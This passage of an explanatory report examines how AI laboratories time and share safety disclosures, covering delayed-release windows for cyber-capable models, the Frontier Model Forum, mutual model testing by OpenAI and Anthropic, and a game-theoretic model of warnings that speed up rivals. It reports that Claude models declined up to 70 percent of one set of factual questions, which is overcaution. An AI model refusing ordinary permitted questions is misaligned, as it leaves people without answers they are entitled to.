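where *D* measures how well defenders do and *c* is the cost of each week's delay. One unit is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 a week, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defenders' result by 3.48 and costs the laboratory 1.2. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. A larger jump in capability justifies a longer window, and a higher cost of delay a shorter one.

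These durations are only illustrative. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value. They got the weekly chances of success by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from test results. The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length, since some head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations, depending on which pair of models they compared. But all the simulations shared the same basic assumptions.

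The most important assumption for a laboratory with competitors is that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere during the window. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. If there is a 5 percent chance each week that a competitor publicly releases a comparable model, a 24-week head start has only a 29 percent chance of lasting its full length. Once the competitor's model is out, the first laboratory loses as much as before from each further week of delay, but the delay no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

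Even without competitors, a laboratory may choose too short a window. In the model, the laboratory values the defenders' safety as much as its own costs, but a real company bears the whole cost of delay and receives only part of the benefit.

### Sharing findings with competitors

If companies tell each other about safety problems, they can learn from each other's mistakes without waiting for a public failure. A company has little to lose by disclosing a fault that affects the whole industry, since an accident at one company may bring regulation on them all. It has more to lose if it sells its product as the safer one and the finding would help competitors catch up.

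Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing privately lets them discuss a weakness before attackers hear of it. But outsiders can't check how much the members tell each other, and developers outside the Forum don't get the information.

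Anyone can read a published incident report. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records. But the company that had the incident decides what to include and when to publish, and it may have good reason to leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they relaxed some of the usual safeguards. Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of one set of factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. A company that tests only its own models may not notice that it has made such a trade-off.

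The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their launches. By the time the companies published the results, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would show a competitor what was coming. Competition was already straining the relationship. In the month the results were published, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

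### When a warning speeds up a rival

Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* models a warning that hints at a laboratory's progress but also lets defenders prepare. The warning makes catching up more valuable to the competitor, but it also makes rushing riskier by confirming the danger.

The warning can make the competitor speed up only if the value of catching up outweighs the drawbacks of rushing, including the added risk. In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the competitor if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't, while the drawbacks amount to 6 once the danger is confirmed. The competitor therefore gains by speeding up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced. Warnings can provoke a race in the example because 70 percent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, but they would not if the figure were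 50 percent.

Advanced laboratories lose the most when a competitor speeds up to catch them, so they withhold warnings more often than other laboratories do. The competitor knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. If it sped up after every warning, too few advanced laboratories would publish warnings to make speeding up worthwhile. In equilibrium, it therefore usually speeds up after only some warnings.

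Outside rewards for publishing, such as subsidies or good publicity, produce more warnings but also more racing. The example gives these results:

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the competitor speeds up after one | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

Without warnings, the probability of an accident is 3.6 percent, so all these changes are small. When there is no reward for publishing, warnings always reduce the risk in this model. A laboratory's only motive is then to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, so it publishes only if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster competitor. A large reward can persuade it to publish even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

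Ding then adds a private channel that reaches fewer defenders but is hidden from the competitor. With the reward of 3.25, adding this channel cuts the chance that the competitor speeds up after a public warning from 61 to about 8 percent, and warnings reduce accident risk more than six times as much as they did without it. If public warnings still provoked a fierce chase, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the competitor would have no reason to chase those that went public. Advanced laboratories use the private channel only if they lose less from reaching fewer defenders than from the risk of being chased. In the example, the private channel gives two-thirds as much protection as a public warning, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose it.

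The Frontier Model Forum doesn't provide such a channel, because its members are the competitors. A laboratory would have to go to a government agency, or directly to the makers of the vulnerable software, and trust them not to let the news leak.

The model covers one warning, one competitor and a lead that the competitor could still overcome. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the competitor instead. Ding also assumes that a warning proves only the danger and contains no other news about the system, but real warnings often do. Anthropic published performance results alongside its April warning about Mythos Preview, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's August warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), likewise reported "significant advancements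 in agentic coding and cybersecurity".

Nobody has shown that either warning made a competitor hurry. Ding finds that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that laboratories react to news of progress in general. OpenAI says it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.
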